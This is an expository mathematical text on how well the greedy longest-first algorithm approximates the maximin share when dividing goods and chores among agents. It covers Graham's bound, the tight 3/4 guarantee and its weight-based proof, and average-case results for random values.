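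So far the best division has been perfectly even. When it is not, the smallest bundle can be empty even if the largest is as small as possible. In the earlier example, three agents divide goods worth 20, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Some bundle has to contain the 20, so T = 20, and the division {20}, {3, 3, 3, 3} and { } attains it. This division is optimal by Graham's standard, but its smallest bundle is worth 0, while the MMS is 6. A theorem that only limits the largest bundle can't rule out such a division, however close its factor is to 1. Ruling it out requires some other fact about how the greedy algorithm places the goods.

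This failure cannot happen with two bundles, because minimizing the larger bundle also maximizes the smaller one. The ratios still do not carry over, because an error that is small relative to the larger bundle can be most of the smaller one. If the goods are worth 10, 1 and 1, then T is 10 and the MMS is 2. Graham's theorem allows a larger bundle of up to 11⅔, which would leave ⅓ for the smaller one, a sixth of the MMS. The greedy algorithm actually returns the best division, {10} and {1, 1}.

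### Where the theorem does apply: chores

Chores are items that burden an agent, such as hours of cleaning. The worst bundle is the most burdensome one, and an agent who divides the chores as evenly as possible minimizes that bundle's burden. Her maximin share is therefore T, the quantity in Graham's theorem.

In *Approximation Algorithms for Max-Min Share Allocations of Indivisible Chores and Goods*, Aziz, Rauchecker and colleagues (2016) derive this from the usual definition by giving each chore a negative value. A bundle that takes 6 hours is worth −6. The bundle that takes longest has the lowest value, so maximizing the lowest value is the same as minimizing the longest time. Huang and Segal-Halevi remark that "minimax share" would fit better, but keep the usual term.

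For chores, then, the natural greedy estimate of an agent's share is the cost of the largest greedy bundle, and Graham's theorem measures its accuracy without any conversion:

MMS ≤ H ≤ (4/3 − 1/(3n)) · MMS.

If two flatmates share chores of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours, the MMS of each is 6 hours and the greedy estimate is 7. If three flatmates share chores of 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 hours, the MMS of each is 9 hours and the estimate is 11. These are the worst cases for two and three people. For any number of people, the estimate exceeds the MMS by less than a third.

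The greedy estimate errs upwards for chores and downwards for goods, which is the safe direction in both cases. If all the flatmates have the same costs, handing out the greedy bundles guarantees each of them at most H hours of work, whereas no division can guarantee everyone less than the MMS. The average bounds the MMS from the other side, from above for goods and from below for chores. With chores of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 hours and two people, the average and the greedy estimate place the MMS between 15 and 17 hours.

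The inequality from the proof can sharpen the estimate for a particular set of chores, because it shows that H exceeds the MMS by at most (1 − 1/n) times the cost of the smallest chore in the most costly greedy bundle. If that chore takes only a few minutes, the estimate is within a few minutes of the MMS, even if other chores take all day. When flatmates assign different costs to the same chores, Aziz and colleagues still guarantee each of them at most 2 − 1/n times her MMS by letting them take turns to pick. Huang and Segal-Halevi point to an algorithm, similar to the greedy one, that achieves Graham's better factor.

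## How far below the maximin share can the greedy value fall?

When the items are goods, the greedy value is always more than three quarters of the MMS. How much more depends on the number of agents. For n agents,

greedy value ≥ (3n − 1)/(4n − 2) · MMS,

and for every n there are goods for which the two sides are equal. The fraction can also be written as 3/4 + 1/(8n − 4), so it falls towards 3/4 as n grows but never gets there.

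| Agents | Lowest possible greedy ratio | As a decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 11/14 | 0.786 |
| 10 | 29/38 | 0.763 |
| Limit for large n | 3/4 | 0.750 |

### From aircraft spares to an exact formula

The problem arose in aircraft maintenance. In 1981 Friesen and Deuermeyer published *Analysis of Greedy Solutions for a Replacement Part Sequencing Problem*, motivated by the gas turbine engines of US airlines and the Air Force. They modelled a machine with two working parts, each with a stock of spares whose lifetimes are known. Nobody repairs or reorders parts, and the aim is to use up the stock with as few installations as possible. They proved that this problem is NP-hard and studied the worst cases of greedy methods that match spares with equal or nearly equal lifetimes.

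A year later, they and Langston studied how to keep every machine running as long as possible, and proved that the greedy ratio is at least 3/4. The index terms for *Scheduling to Maximize the Minimum Processor Finish Time in a Multiprocessor System* include fleet sizing as well as maintenance. Fleet sizing is probably there because a fixed stock of spares keeps a larger fleet in service for a shorter time, so an operator has to choose between a larger fleet and a longer time in service.

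No constant larger than 3/4 works for all n, but the guarantee could still be improved for any particular n. Walter (2010), in *Comparing the Minimum Completion Times of Two Longest-First Scheduling-Heuristics*, credits Csirik, Kellerer and Woeginger with finding the exact guarantee for each n. Their 1992 paper, *The exact LPT-bound for maximizing the minimum completion time*, replaced 3/4 with (3n − 1)/(4n − 2), which raises the guarantee for two agents from 75% to 83% of the MMS.

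### Goods that attain the bound

The worst case for n agents has two goods of each value from 2n − 1 down to n, plus n − 1 more goods worth n each. For two agents, the values are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, so the greedy value is 5 and the MMS is 6. These five values are also Graham's worst case for the largest bundle.

For three agents the values are 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The algorithm starts three bundles with 5, 5 and 4. It then adds the other 4 to the first 4 and a 3 to each 5, so all three bundles are worth 8. The last two 3s go into different bundles and raise them to 11, while the third stays at 8. In the best division every bundle is worth 10.

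| Agents | Greedy division | Best division | Greedy value | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {3, 2, 2}, {3, 2} | {3, 3}, {2, 2, 2} | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | {5, 3, 3}, {5, 3, 3}, {4, 4} | {5, 5}, {4, 3, 3}, {4, 3, 3} | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | {7, 4, 4}, {7, 4, 4}, {6, 5, 4}, {6, 5} | {7, 7}, {6, 4, 4}, {6, 4, 4}, {5, 5, 4} | 11 | 14 |

The same thing happens for every n. After 2n goods, all greedy bundles are worth 3n − 1. The remaining n − 1 goods, worth n each, go to different bundles, so one bundle stays at 3n − 1. The best division puts the two goods worth 2n − 1 together, for a total of 4n − 2. It then pairs 2n − 2 with n, 2n − 3 with n + 1, and so on, which gives n − 1 pairs worth 3n − 2 each. Adding one of the remaining goods to each pair brings these bundles to 4n − 2 as well.

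Graham's example has the same goods but n − 2 fewer of value n. Only one good arrives after the bundles are level, which puts the largest bundle well above its optimal value but leaves the smallest only slightly below its own. The smallest bundle falls furthest below the maximin share when every other bundle gets another good and it doesn't.

### The mistake the algorithm makes

In these examples, the greedy division and the best one both have one bundle of two goods and n − 1 bundles of three, but they differ in which goods make up the pair. A bundle of only two goods needs the two most valuable ones, but the greedy algorithm puts those in separate bundles in its first two steps and never moves them. With two agents, this separation accounts for the whole loss, because the smallest bundle is worth at most 5 in any division that separates the 3s.

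Separating the two 3s would be optimal if there were only four goods, worth 3, 3, 2 and 2, since the best division would be {3, 2} and {3, 2}. A fifth good worth 2 raises the MMS from 5 to 6, but reaching 6 requires regrouping the goods already placed. In the running example, separating the 8 and the 7 similarly gives a ratio of 13/15, or about 0.87.

### Why two agents never do worse than 5/6

The two cases in Graham's proof give this bound, though his factor alone does not. Let T be the value of the larger bundle in the best division, so the goods are worth MMS + T in total. Let x be the value of the last good the greedy algorithm put in its larger bundle.

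If x is more than T/3, Graham's argument shows that the larger greedy bundle is worth exactly T. The smaller one is then worth the MMS, so the ratio is 1.

If x is at most T/3, we can use the fact that the larger bundle was no larger than the other one just before x arrived. The two final bundles therefore differ by at most x, and the greedy value L satisfies

L ≥ (MMS + T − x)/2 ≥ (MMS + T − T/3)/2 = MMS/2 + T/3.

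Since T is at least the MMS, the right-hand side is at least 5/6 of the MMS. The argument works only for two bundles, and the proof for three or more needs different ideas.

### What the descending order contributes

List scheduling, which takes the goods in any order, has a much worse guarantee of 1/n of the MMS. Suppose n goods worth 1 arrive first, followed by n − 1 goods worth n. Each bundle gets a small good, and then all but one get a large good, so the smallest bundle is worth 1. The MMS is n, because putting each large good in its own bundle and all the small goods in the last one makes every bundle worth n.

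The greedy value L cannot fall below 1/n of the MMS. If we remove the last good from every bundle except the smallest, each bundle is worth at most L, for the reason given earlier, so the remaining goods are worth at most nL in total. In any division into n bundles, the n − 1 removed goods occupy at most n − 1 bundles, so some bundle contains none of them and is worth at most nL. Hence the MMS is at most nL. This argument holds for any order of the goods, so the improvement from 1/n to more than 3/4 is entirely due to sorting them.

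Sorting alone is not sufficient, though. Walter studied a restricted version of the greedy algorithm that hands out the sorted goods in rounds of n, one to each bundle per round. This is useful when all bundles must contain the same number of goods. Walter proved that its smallest bundle is never worth more than the greedy value and can be worth barely more than 1/n of the MMS. If two agents share one good worth 100 and a hundred goods worth 1 each, the greedy algorithm puts the large good in its own bundle and returns 100, which is the MMS. The restricted version has to keep adding small goods to the large one's bundle, so its smaller bundle is worth only 51.

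### The largest bundle compared with the smallest

An agent who wants an even division might try to raise the smallest bundle, lower the largest, or narrow the gap between them. With three or more bundles, these aims can require different divisions. Walter gives the example of three bundles and goods worth 46, 39, 27, 26, 16, 13 and 10:

| Aim | Best division | Smallest bundle | Largest bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
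| Raise the smallest | {46, 10}, {39, 26}, {27, 16, 13} | 56 | 65 |
| Lower the largest | {46, 16}, {39, 13, 10}, {27, 26} | 53 | 62 |
| Narrow the gap | {46, 13}, {39, 16}, {27, 26, 10} | 55 | 63 |

The greedy algorithm returns the division with the narrowest gap between its largest and smallest bundles. Its smallest bundle is one unit below the MMS, and its largest is one unit above the lowest possible value.

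Coffman and Langston measured evenness by the ratio of the largest bundle's value to the smallest's. In *A performance guarantee for the greedy set-partitioning algorithm* (1984), they proved that the greedy division's ratio is at most 7/5 times the smallest possible ratio, and that no smaller constant works for any n. The goods 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 are again the worst case for two agents, with greedy bundles of 7 and 5 where 6 and 6 are possible. Adding one good worth 6 for each extra agent keeps the greedy ratio at 7/5, because each added good stays alone in its bundle.

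If the goods can be divided perfectly evenly, the 7/5 bound also gives a lower bound on the smallest bundle's value, L. The other n − 1 bundles are each worth at most 7L/5, and adding up all the bundles gives L ≥ 5n/(7n − 2) · MMS. For three agents this factor is 0.79, close to the true worst case of 0.80 and far above the 5/9 that followed from Graham's theorem. For large n it approaches 5/7, whereas the calculation from Graham's theorem gave a negative number. The bound is weaker for goods that cannot be divided evenly, because the best quotient is then above 1.

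Wu (2006), in *An analysis of the LPT algorithm for the max-min and the min-ratio*, derived tight bounds for both the smallest bundle and the quotient. The paper's catalogued references include Graham's 1969 article but not the 1982, 1984 or 1992 papers, though one entry has no title and could be one of them. Wu may well have solved both problems independently.

### Goods on which the algorithm does better

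Very valuable goods do not worsen the greedy ratio. Alon, Azar and colleagues observe in *Approximation Schemes for Scheduling on Parallel Machines* that if a good is worth at least the proportional share, some best division leaves it alone in its bundle. The greedy algorithm does too. It would add another good to that bundle only if every bundle were already worth at least the proportional share, and the bundles would then be worth more in total than all the goods. So one can remove the good and one agent without changing the greedy value or the MMS. One can then recompute the proportional share and repeat the process. If this reduces ten agents to three, the greedy ratio is at least 4/5 rather than 29/38.

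The algorithm is also exact when there are at most n + 2 goods. If there are exactly n + 2 and the MMS is positive, every bundle in a best division contains something, so at least n − 2 bundles contain a single good. We can swap these single goods for the n − 2 most valuable ones without bringing any bundle below the MMS, because each single good was worth at least the MMS on its own, and so is any bundle that receives it. Four goods remain for two bundles, and checking the few possible divisions shows that the greedy algorithm divides them optimally. With n + 1 goods the same swap leaves three goods for two bundles, and with n or fewer the algorithm gives each good its own bundle, which is optimal. This explains why the five goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 caused an error for two agents but not for three or more. With n + 3 goods errors are possible for every n, as the example with the added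 6s shows.

In the most useful exact case, each distinct positive value divides the next larger one. The greedy value then equals the MMS for any number of agents and any number of goods of each value. Powers of 2 satisfy this condition, and so do coins worth 1, 5 and 25 cents. Dimes and quarters do not, because 10 does not divide 25. If two people split two quarters and five dimes, the greedy algorithm gives them 55 and 45 cents, although they could get 50 cents each if one took the quarters and the other took the dimes.

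The greedy value can be below the MMS even when the smallest value divides all the others. With two agents and goods worth 6, 6, 4, 4, 4 and 1, where 4 does not divide 6, the greedy value is 11 and the MMS is 12.

For any target t, a division's shortfall is the sum of the amounts by which its bundles fall below t. The condition works because, at every step and for every t, the greedy division of the goods placed so far has the smallest possible shortfall. This is true at the start, when all bundles are empty. Suppose it is true just before a good worth d is placed. The value of every earlier good is a multiple of d, so every bundle's value is too.

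- If t is also a multiple of d, any bundle below t lacks at least d. The greedy algorithm gives the good to the smallest bundle, which reduces the shortfall by the full d unless it was already zero. No placement can reduce it by more.
- If t lies between two multiples of d, no bundle's value lies strictly between those multiples, so the shortfall changes in a straight line from one to the other. The greedy division is at least as good as any other at both ends, and hence also in between.

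When all the goods are placed and t equals the MMS, a best division has no shortfall. The greedy division therefore has none either, and its smallest bundle is worth the MMS. For any t, the difference between the total excess above t and the total shortfall is the same for every division, so the greedy division also makes the largest bundle as small as possible.

Coffman, Garey and Johnson studied such values in *Bin packing with divisible item sizes* (1987). Bin packing asks for the fewest bins of a fixed capacity that can hold a set of items. They showed that first-fit decreasing solves it optimally when the sizes are divisible, and obtained similar results for scheduling. If the largest size also divides the capacity, the items don't need to be sorted. This extra condition doesn't apply to the greedy algorithm, which has no capacity limit.

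Regular spacing between the values cannot replace divisibility. Many packing problems are easy when all sizes are powers of one integer, but Leung proved in *Bin packing with restricted piece sizes* that they remain NP-hard when the base can be any positive rational. The worst case for two agents uses only the values 3 and 2, which are, up to scale, consecutive powers of 3/2.

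## Why does the greedy value never fall below three quarters of the maximin share?

A greedy division can contain very valuable bundles that don't affect how low the smallest bundle's value is. To prove a lower bound on the greedy ratio, we can remove such bundles and compare the rest with the smallest one. Removing only the bundles with a single good is enough to show that the greedy value L is more than half of the MMS.

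### More than half

We fix one greedy bundle worth L and call it the smallest, even if others tie with it. If some other greedy bundle contains only one good, we remove that good and one agent. The greedy algorithm would place the remaining goods exactly as before, so L stays the same. The MMS does not fall, because we can take a best division of the original goods, break up the bundle that contained the removed good, and give its other goods to the remaining n − 1 bundles, which are all still worth at least the old MMS. The removal therefore never raises the greedy ratio, so any lower bound we prove afterwards also holds for the original goods.

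Repeat this until every bundle except the smallest has at least two goods. The last good in such a bundle is its least valuable, so it accounts for at most half of the bundle's value. Without it the bundle is worth at most L, as shown earlier, so the whole bundle is worth at most 2L. If n agents remain, the goods are worth at most L + (n − 1) · 2L = (2n − 1)L in total. They are also worth at least n times the MMS, so

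L ≥ n/(2n − 1) · MMS.

This fraction is 2/3 for two agents and falls towards 1/2 as n grows. Because it is larger for smaller n, it doesn't matter how many agents we removed along the way.

### Why this proof cannot reach three quarters

The proof uses only one property of the greedy division, envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), which here means that removing any good from any bundle leaves at most L. *Comparing Approximate Relaxations of Envy-Freeness* (2018) has a more general bound for allocations that satisfy EFX only up to a factor α. Such an allocation gives every agent at least αn/(α + 2n − 2) of her MMS, or n/(2n − 1) when α = 1.

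The word "any" matters because a weaker property, envy-freeness up to one good, requires only that removing some good from the other bundle eliminates the envy. The same paper shows that this weaker property guarantees only a fraction of order 1/n of the MMS. List scheduling has only the weaker property, and its guarantee is 1/n. According to *Symmetry exploitation for Online Machine Covering with Bounded Migration* (2016), no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more if it must place each good permanently as it arrives. An algorithm can guarantee half of the MMS if, at each arrival, it may also move earlier goods worth no more in total than the new one.

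EFX alone does not imply a ratio of 3/4. For example, four goods worth 2, 2, 1 and 1 can be divided into {2, 2} and {1, 1}. This division is EFX because removing a good from the first bundle leaves 2, which equals the value of the second bundle. But the MMS is 3, so the second bundle is worth only 2/3 of it. For four agents, the 2018 paper gives 8/13 as the best guarantee that EFX provides. *Tight Maximin Share Guarantees of EFX and PMMS* (2026) finds that the best constant that holds for any number of agents is 10/17, or about 0.59.

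The 2026 paper also relates EFX to a scheduling game in which each job's owner wants it on a machine with as little total work as possible. A schedule is a pure Nash equilibrium if no owner can gain by moving their job, which is true exactly when removing any job from any machine leaves no more work than the least busy machine has. The greedy schedule is always an equilibrium, but so is the schedule with jobs {2, 2} on one machine and {1, 1} on the other. To prove a better bound for the greedy algorithm, we therefore have to use the order in which it places the goods.

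### Removing pairs as well

Some bundles of two goods can also be removed without lowering the MMS. A bundle Q dominates a bundle P if Q contains a separate group of goods for each good in P, and each group is worth at least as much as the good it matches. For example, {6, 5, 4} dominates {7, 4}, because 6 and 5 together are worth at least 7, and 4 is worth at least 4.

If a bundle Q in a best division dominates a greedy bundle P other than the smallest, we can remove P and one agent. We first swap each good in P with the group in Q that covers it. No other bundle loses value, and Q ends up containing all of P. (If a good in P was already in Q, the swap happens inside Q, and every group stays worth at least as much as the good it covers.) We then remove P and give any goods left in Q to the other bundles. The remaining n − 1 bundles are each worth at least the old MMS. As before, the greedy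 algorithm places the remaining goods just as it did with P present.

We can do this when a greedy bundle consists of exactly two goods worth x and y, with y placed second and x at most 2y. In that case, every division of the goods into n bundles contains a bundle that dominates {x, y}.

In the running example with three agents, the greedy bundles are {8}, {7, 4} and {6, 5}. Before placing the 5, the algorithm has put 8, 7 and 6 in separate bundles. Any division into three bundles must put two of the four goods 8, 7, 6 and 5 together, and any two of them dominate {6, 5}. For {7, 4}, even if a division puts the 8 and the 7 each in a bundle alone, the third bundle is {6, 5, 4}, which also dominates {7, 4}.

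For the general proof, let x be the k-th good in the order, and count the goods up to and including y. We can call these the early goods. Since x started a new bundle, the k − 1 goods before it did too. In the greedy division:

- The k − 1 bundles that those goods started contain at least one early good each.
- The bundle {x, y} contains two.
- The other n − k bundles were empty when x arrived. Just before y was placed, {x} was the smallest bundle, so each of them was worth at least x. None of their goods is worth more than x, so each contains at least two early goods. (If one contained a single good worth exactly x, it would tie with {x}. We can break ties in favour of the bundle that most recently received a good, and y would then have gone there.)

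There are therefore at least (k − 1) + 2 + 2(n − k) = 2n − k + 1 early goods.

Now suppose another division has no bundle that dominates {x, y}. Each of the first k goods must be the only early good in its bundle, because it and a second early good would cover x and y. These goods therefore occupy k different bundles. Each of the other n − k bundles has at most two early goods. If one had three, two of them would together be worth at least 2y and so cover x, and the third would cover y. The division therefore contains at most k + 2(n − k) = 2n − k early goods, which is one fewer than there are.

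### More than two thirds

Remove all the single goods and all the pairs with x ≤ 2y, always keeping the smallest bundle. In every other bundle that remains, the last good is worth at most half as much as the goods placed before it. This is true of a pair because x is more than 2y, and of a larger bundle because at least two goods came earlier and each is worth at least as much as the last. The earlier goods are worth at most L, so the whole bundle is worth at most 3L/2. Adding up the bundles gives n · MMS ≤ L + (n − 1) · 3L/2, or

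L ≥ 2n/(3n − 1) · MMS.

*Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* (2017) reaches the same fraction differently. It sets aside a group of valuable greedy bundles together, rather than removing them one at a time, and shows that an equal number of bundles in a best division are together worth at least as much. The remaining bundles in the best division are therefore together worth no more than the remaining greedy bundles, each of which is worth at most 3/2 times as much as the smallest.

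The fraction is 4/5 for two agents and 3/4 for three. With four or more agents it is below 3/4, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of agents grows. To prove the 3/4 bound for four or more agents, we have to look at how the goods fit into the bundles of a best division, because adding up their values is not enough.

### A counterexample with as few agents as possible

Deuermeyer, Friesen and Langston proved the 3/4 bound in *Scheduling to Maximize the Minimum Processor Finish Time in a Multiprocessor System*. The proof below merges several of their steps into the fact about pairs.

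Suppose the bound fails for some goods. We can scale their values so that some division, which we call the target division, has n bundles worth at least 4 each, while L is less than 3. Among all such counterexamples, we choose one with the fewest agents. No target bundle can dominate a greedy bundle other than the smallest, since removing that greedy bundle would give a counterexample with fewer agents.

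The greedy algorithm always adds a good to the smallest bundle, which is never worth more than L. So once a bundle is worth 3 or more, it is closed and receives nothing else. Two other facts follow from the removals above:

- Every greedy bundle except the smallest contains at least two goods. Since removing any one of them leaves at most L, every good is worth less than 3.
- If a greedy bundle other than the smallest is a pair, its first good is worth more than twice its second.

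The target division is worth at least 4n in total, and the smallest greedy bundle is worth less than 3, so some greedy bundle ends up worth more than 4. Let f be the first good that lifts a bundle above 4. Just before the greedy algorithm places f, every greedy bundle is worth at least 8/3.

To see why, suppose the bundle that received f was worth less than 8/3 before f was added. Then f is worth more than 4/3. All earlier goods are worth at least as much as f, so any two of them are worth more than 8/3, and the bundle held at most one. It held exactly one, x, because f alone is worth less than 3. The bundle therefore closed as the pair {x, f}. But x is worth less than 8/3, which is less than twice the value of f, and we have already ruled out pairs in which x is worth less than twice as much as f.

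### Separating large goods from small ones

Adding the good f raised a bundle's value from at most L, which is less than 3, to more than 4, so f is worth more than 1. The greedy algorithm therefore places every good worth between 1/3 and 1 after f, when every bundle is already worth at least 8/3. Such a good raises its bundle's value to at least 3 and closes the bundle.

We can therefore raise the value of every good in that range to exactly 1. Each still goes to the same bundle and closes it, so later goods go to the same bundles as before. The smallest bundle contains none of the raised goods, so L does not change, and the target bundles can only gain value. The result is still a counterexample with the same number of agents, and everything proved so far applies to it.

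Every good is now either large, worth at least 1, or small, worth less than 1/3. When the greedy algorithm assigns the first small good, every bundle already contains large goods worth at least 8/3. The small goods in a bundle that ends below 3 are therefore worth less than 1/3 in total. If a bundle reaches 3, the small goods before the last one are worth less than 1/3 in total, and the last one is also worth less than 1/3, so all its small goods together are worth less than 2/3.

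### What the weights do

The proof gives each good a weight that measures how much of a bundle it fills. Comparing total values wouldn't lead to a contradiction, because some greedy bundles are worth more than 4 and can make up for the smallest. But no greedy bundle weighs more than 4, however valuable it is, and the smallest weighs less than 4. Every target bundle weighs at least 4, so the target bundles have a greater total weight than the greedy ones. This is a contradiction, because both divisions contain the same goods.

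A third of a full bundle weighs 4/3. The weight of a good depends on its greedy bundle:

| Goods | Weight |
|---|---|
| A large good with no other large good in its greedy bundle | 8/3 |
| The more valuable good in a greedy bundle of exactly two large goods worth at least 3 together | 8/3 |
| Any other large good | 4/3 |
| All small goods in a greedy bundle worth at least 3 | 4/3 in total |
| All small goods in a greedy bundle worth less than 3 | 2/3 in total |

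Small goods in the same greedy bundle share their total weight in proportion to their values.

A greedy bundle has at least one large good and at most three, because three large goods are worth at least 3 and close it. This leaves only a few possible weights:

| Greedy bundle | Weight if worth at least 3 | Weight if worth less than 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three large goods | 4 | cannot occur |
| Two large goods | 4 | 8/3 |
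| Two large goods and some small ones | 4 | 10/3 |
| One large good | cannot occur | 8/3 |
| One large good and some small ones | 4 | 10/3 |

At least one greedy bundle is worth less than 3 and so weighs at most 10/3. The others weigh at most 4 each, so all the goods together weigh at most 4(n − 1) + 10/3 = 4n − 2/3.

### Weighing the target bundles

Most of the cases follow from two facts. One is that every small good weighs more than twice its value. In a greedy bundle worth at least 3, the small goods are together worth less than 2/3 and share a weight of 4/3. In a bundle worth less than 3, they are together worth less than 1/3 and share a weight of 2/3.

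The other fact is that every good worth at least 2 weighs 8/3. If it is the only large good in its greedy bundle, it has this weight by definition. If the bundle contains another large good, the two close the bundle at 3 or more, so they form a pair. The good worth at least 2 must be the more valuable of the two. Otherwise the more valuable one, being worth less than 3, would be worth less than twice the other, which we have ruled out.

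Now consider a target bundle, which is worth at least 4, by the number of large goods in it.

- With no large goods, it weighs more than 8.
- With one large good worth x, its small goods are worth at least 4 − x and weigh more than 8 − 2x. If x is less than 2, they weigh more than 4 by themselves. If x is at least 2, it is still less than 3, so the small goods weigh more than 2 and the large one weighs 8/3.
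- With three or more large goods, it weighs at least 3 · 4/3 = 4.

This leaves target bundles with two large goods, x and y, where x is at least y. If x is at least 2, the two goods weigh at least 8/3 + 4/3 = 4. If x is less than 2 and the two are worth at most 10/3 together, the small goods are worth at least 2/3 and weigh more than 4/3. The large goods weigh at least 4/3 each, so the bundle weighs more than 4.

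The hardest case is when x is less than 2 but x + y is more than 10/3, so there may be very few small goods. Here x is more than 5/3. If x weighs 8/3, the two large goods weigh at least 4. So suppose x weighs 4/3, which means its greedy bundle contains another large good.

The good x must have come first in that bundle. Otherwise the first two goods would each be worth at least x, and so more than 5/3. They would close the bundle as a pair, and the larger would be worth less than twice the smaller because it is worth less than 3. Let z be the second good, which is also large. If x and z were worth 3 or more together, they would close the bundle and x would weigh 8/3. So z is worth less than 3 − x.

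The good f is the first to lift a greedy bundle above 4. All bundles had reached 8/3 just before f arrived, and x alone is worth less than 2, so z was already in the bundle. Since the goods arrive in descending order, f is worth at most z, which is less than 3 − x. Because f lifted the smallest bundle above 4, every greedy bundle was worth more than 4 − f just before f arrived, and therefore more than 1 + x. The small goods all came later, so they had even less room than before.

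Write d for 2 − x, so that every greedy bundle was worth more than 3 − d before the small goods arrived. Then:

- If a greedy bundle ends below 3, its small goods are worth less than d and share a weight of 2/3. Each weighs more than 2/(3d) times its value.
- If a greedy bundle reaches 3 and has two or more small goods, those before the last are worth less than d. The last is worth no more than any of them, so all the small goods together are worth less than 2d. They share a weight of 4/3, and again each weighs more than 2/(3d) times its value.
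- If a greedy bundle reaches 3 and has only one small good, that good weighs 4/3.

The small goods in the target bundle are worth at least 4 − x − y, which is at least 4 − 2x = 2d. Either a single small good weighs 4/3, or the small goods together weigh more than 2d · 2/(3d) = 4/3. The target bundle also contains the two large goods, so it weighs at least 4/3 + 4/3 + 4/3 = 4.

The n target bundles together weigh at least 4n, but the same goods weigh at most 4n − 2/3 in the greedy division, so no counterexample exists. Scheduling papers often state the result as a reciprocal. For example, *Symmetry exploitation for Online Machine Covering with Bounded Migration* calls the greedy algorithm a 4/3-approximation.

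*Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* (2021) uses prices much like these weights. It prices the goods so that no bundle costs more than 1 and one costs strictly less, which puts the average price of a bundle below 1. An agent who can spend that average can buy at most one large good, for example, because each costs 2/3. She can always afford a bundle worth her MMS, because in any division at least one bundle costs no more than the average. An upper limit on the value she can buy is therefore also an upper limit on her MMS.

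### What the exact ratio requires

The weights depend on L being less than 3 when the MMS is 4. In the worst case for four agents, the greedy value is just above that threshold. The goods are worth 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4, the greedy value is 11, and the MMS is 14. When all values are scaled so that the MMS is 4, each 7 becomes 2, each 4 becomes about 1.14, and the greedy value becomes about 3.14.

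Adding a 4 to a 7 makes a bundle worth 3.14 on this scale. In a counterexample to the 3/4 bound, that bundle would close, and the 7 would weigh 8/3. Here the smallest bundle is also worth 3.14, so the bundle with the 7 receives another 4, and the 7 weighs only 4/3. The best division puts the two 7s together in a bundle that weighs 8/3 instead of 4, so there is no contradiction.

On the same scale, the exact ratio for n agents corresponds to a greedy value of 3 + 1/(2n − 1). To prove it, Csirik, Kellerer and Woeginger had to rule out greedy values between 3 and this number as well, where goods worth 2 and 1 do not necessarily close a bundle. The bound in *The exact LPT-bound for maximizing the minimum completion time* therefore has to depend on n, unlike the weights above. The table compares it with the bounds proved here:

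| Agents | Removing single goods | Removing pairs too | Weights | Exact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.727 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.690 | 0.750 | 0.763 |
| Limit for large n | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

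## How good is the greedy value when the goods' values are random?

When the goods' values are random, the greedy value is usually much closer to the MMS than its worst-case guarantee of three quarters of the MMS. For two agents and 100 goods with values uniform between 0 and 1, the greedy value averages more than 24.99, while the MMS averages at most 25. In the worst cases, the bundles are all level just before the last few goods are assigned, and those goods are large, but when there are many random goods, the last ones are usually tiny.

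### What "on average" can mean

Rinnooy Kan's *Probabilistic Analysis of Algorithms* introduces the subject with two thieves who regularly divide their loot. Because the loot differs each time, they may care more about how a method performs over many divisions than about its worst case. In the usual model, the goods' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the number of agents n stays fixed while the number of goods m grows.

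The absolute error of the greedy value L is MMS − L. The relative error is the absolute error divided by the MMS, which equals 1 minus the greedy ratio. The MMS grows roughly in proportion to m, so the relative error can approach zero even if the absolute error stays the same.

An error tends to zero in expectation if its average over all random sets of m goods tends to zero as m grows. It tends to zero almost surely if, with probability 1, the error for a single set tends to zero as we keep adding random goods to it. Neither statement guarantees anything about a particular set of goods.

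The relative error is the easier one to bound. As shown earlier, L is at least V/n − ((n − 1)/n) · v₁, where V is the total value and v₁ the value of the largest good, so L is at least a fraction 1 − (n − 1)v₁/V of the proportional share. With uniform values between 0 and 1, v₁ is at most 1 and V is close to m/2, so this fraction tends to 1 as m grows. Lenstra and Shmoys use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability of exceptions for the largest bundle, and it works for the smallest too. The probability that V is below m/4 is at most e^(−m/8), and otherwise the greedy ratio is at least 1 − 4(n − 1)/m. For two agents and 100 goods, the ratio is therefore at least 0.96, except in at most about four cases in a million.

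None of this depends on the order of the goods, so list scheduling also has a vanishing relative error. *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Multiprocessor Scheduling Heuristics for the Makespan Minimization* gives a similar result for H, the value of the largest bundle, and T, its smallest possible value. The mean of H/T approaches 1 and its variance approaches 0 at a rate of at least n log m / m, provided that very large values are exponentially rare. The benefit of sorting is a smaller absolute error.

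### Two agents and uniform values

The most precise result is for two bundles and values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Coffman, Frederickson and Lueker (1984), in *A Note on Expected Makespans for Largest-First Sequences of Independent Tasks*, proved that the expected value of the larger greedy bundle satisfies

m/4 + 1/(4(m + 1)) ≤ E[H] ≤ m/4 + e/(2(m + 1)),

where e is about 2.718. The two bundles add up to the total, whose expected value is m/2. The smaller bundle therefore falls short of half the total by exactly as much as the larger one exceeds it:

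m/4 − e/(2(m + 1)) ≤ E[L] ≤ m/4 − 1/(4(m + 1)).

They also analysed the restricted algorithm that takes the sorted goods in pairs and puts one good from each pair in each bundle. Its larger bundle has an expected value of exactly m/4 + 1/(2(m + 1)). By Walter's theorem, its smaller bundle is never worth more than the greedy value, so we can replace the e in the lower bound on E[L] with 1.

| | 20 goods | 100 goods |
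|---|---|---|
| Expected proportional share | 5 | 25 |
| Expected greedy value is at most | 4.988 | 24.998 |
| Expected greedy value is at least (1984 bound) | 4.935 | 24.987 |
| Expected greedy value is at least (with Walter's theorem) | 4.976 | 24.995 |

With 20 goods, the expected greedy value is at least 99.5% of the expected proportional share, and with 100 goods it is at least 99.98%. The worst-case guarantee for two agents is 83% of the MMS.

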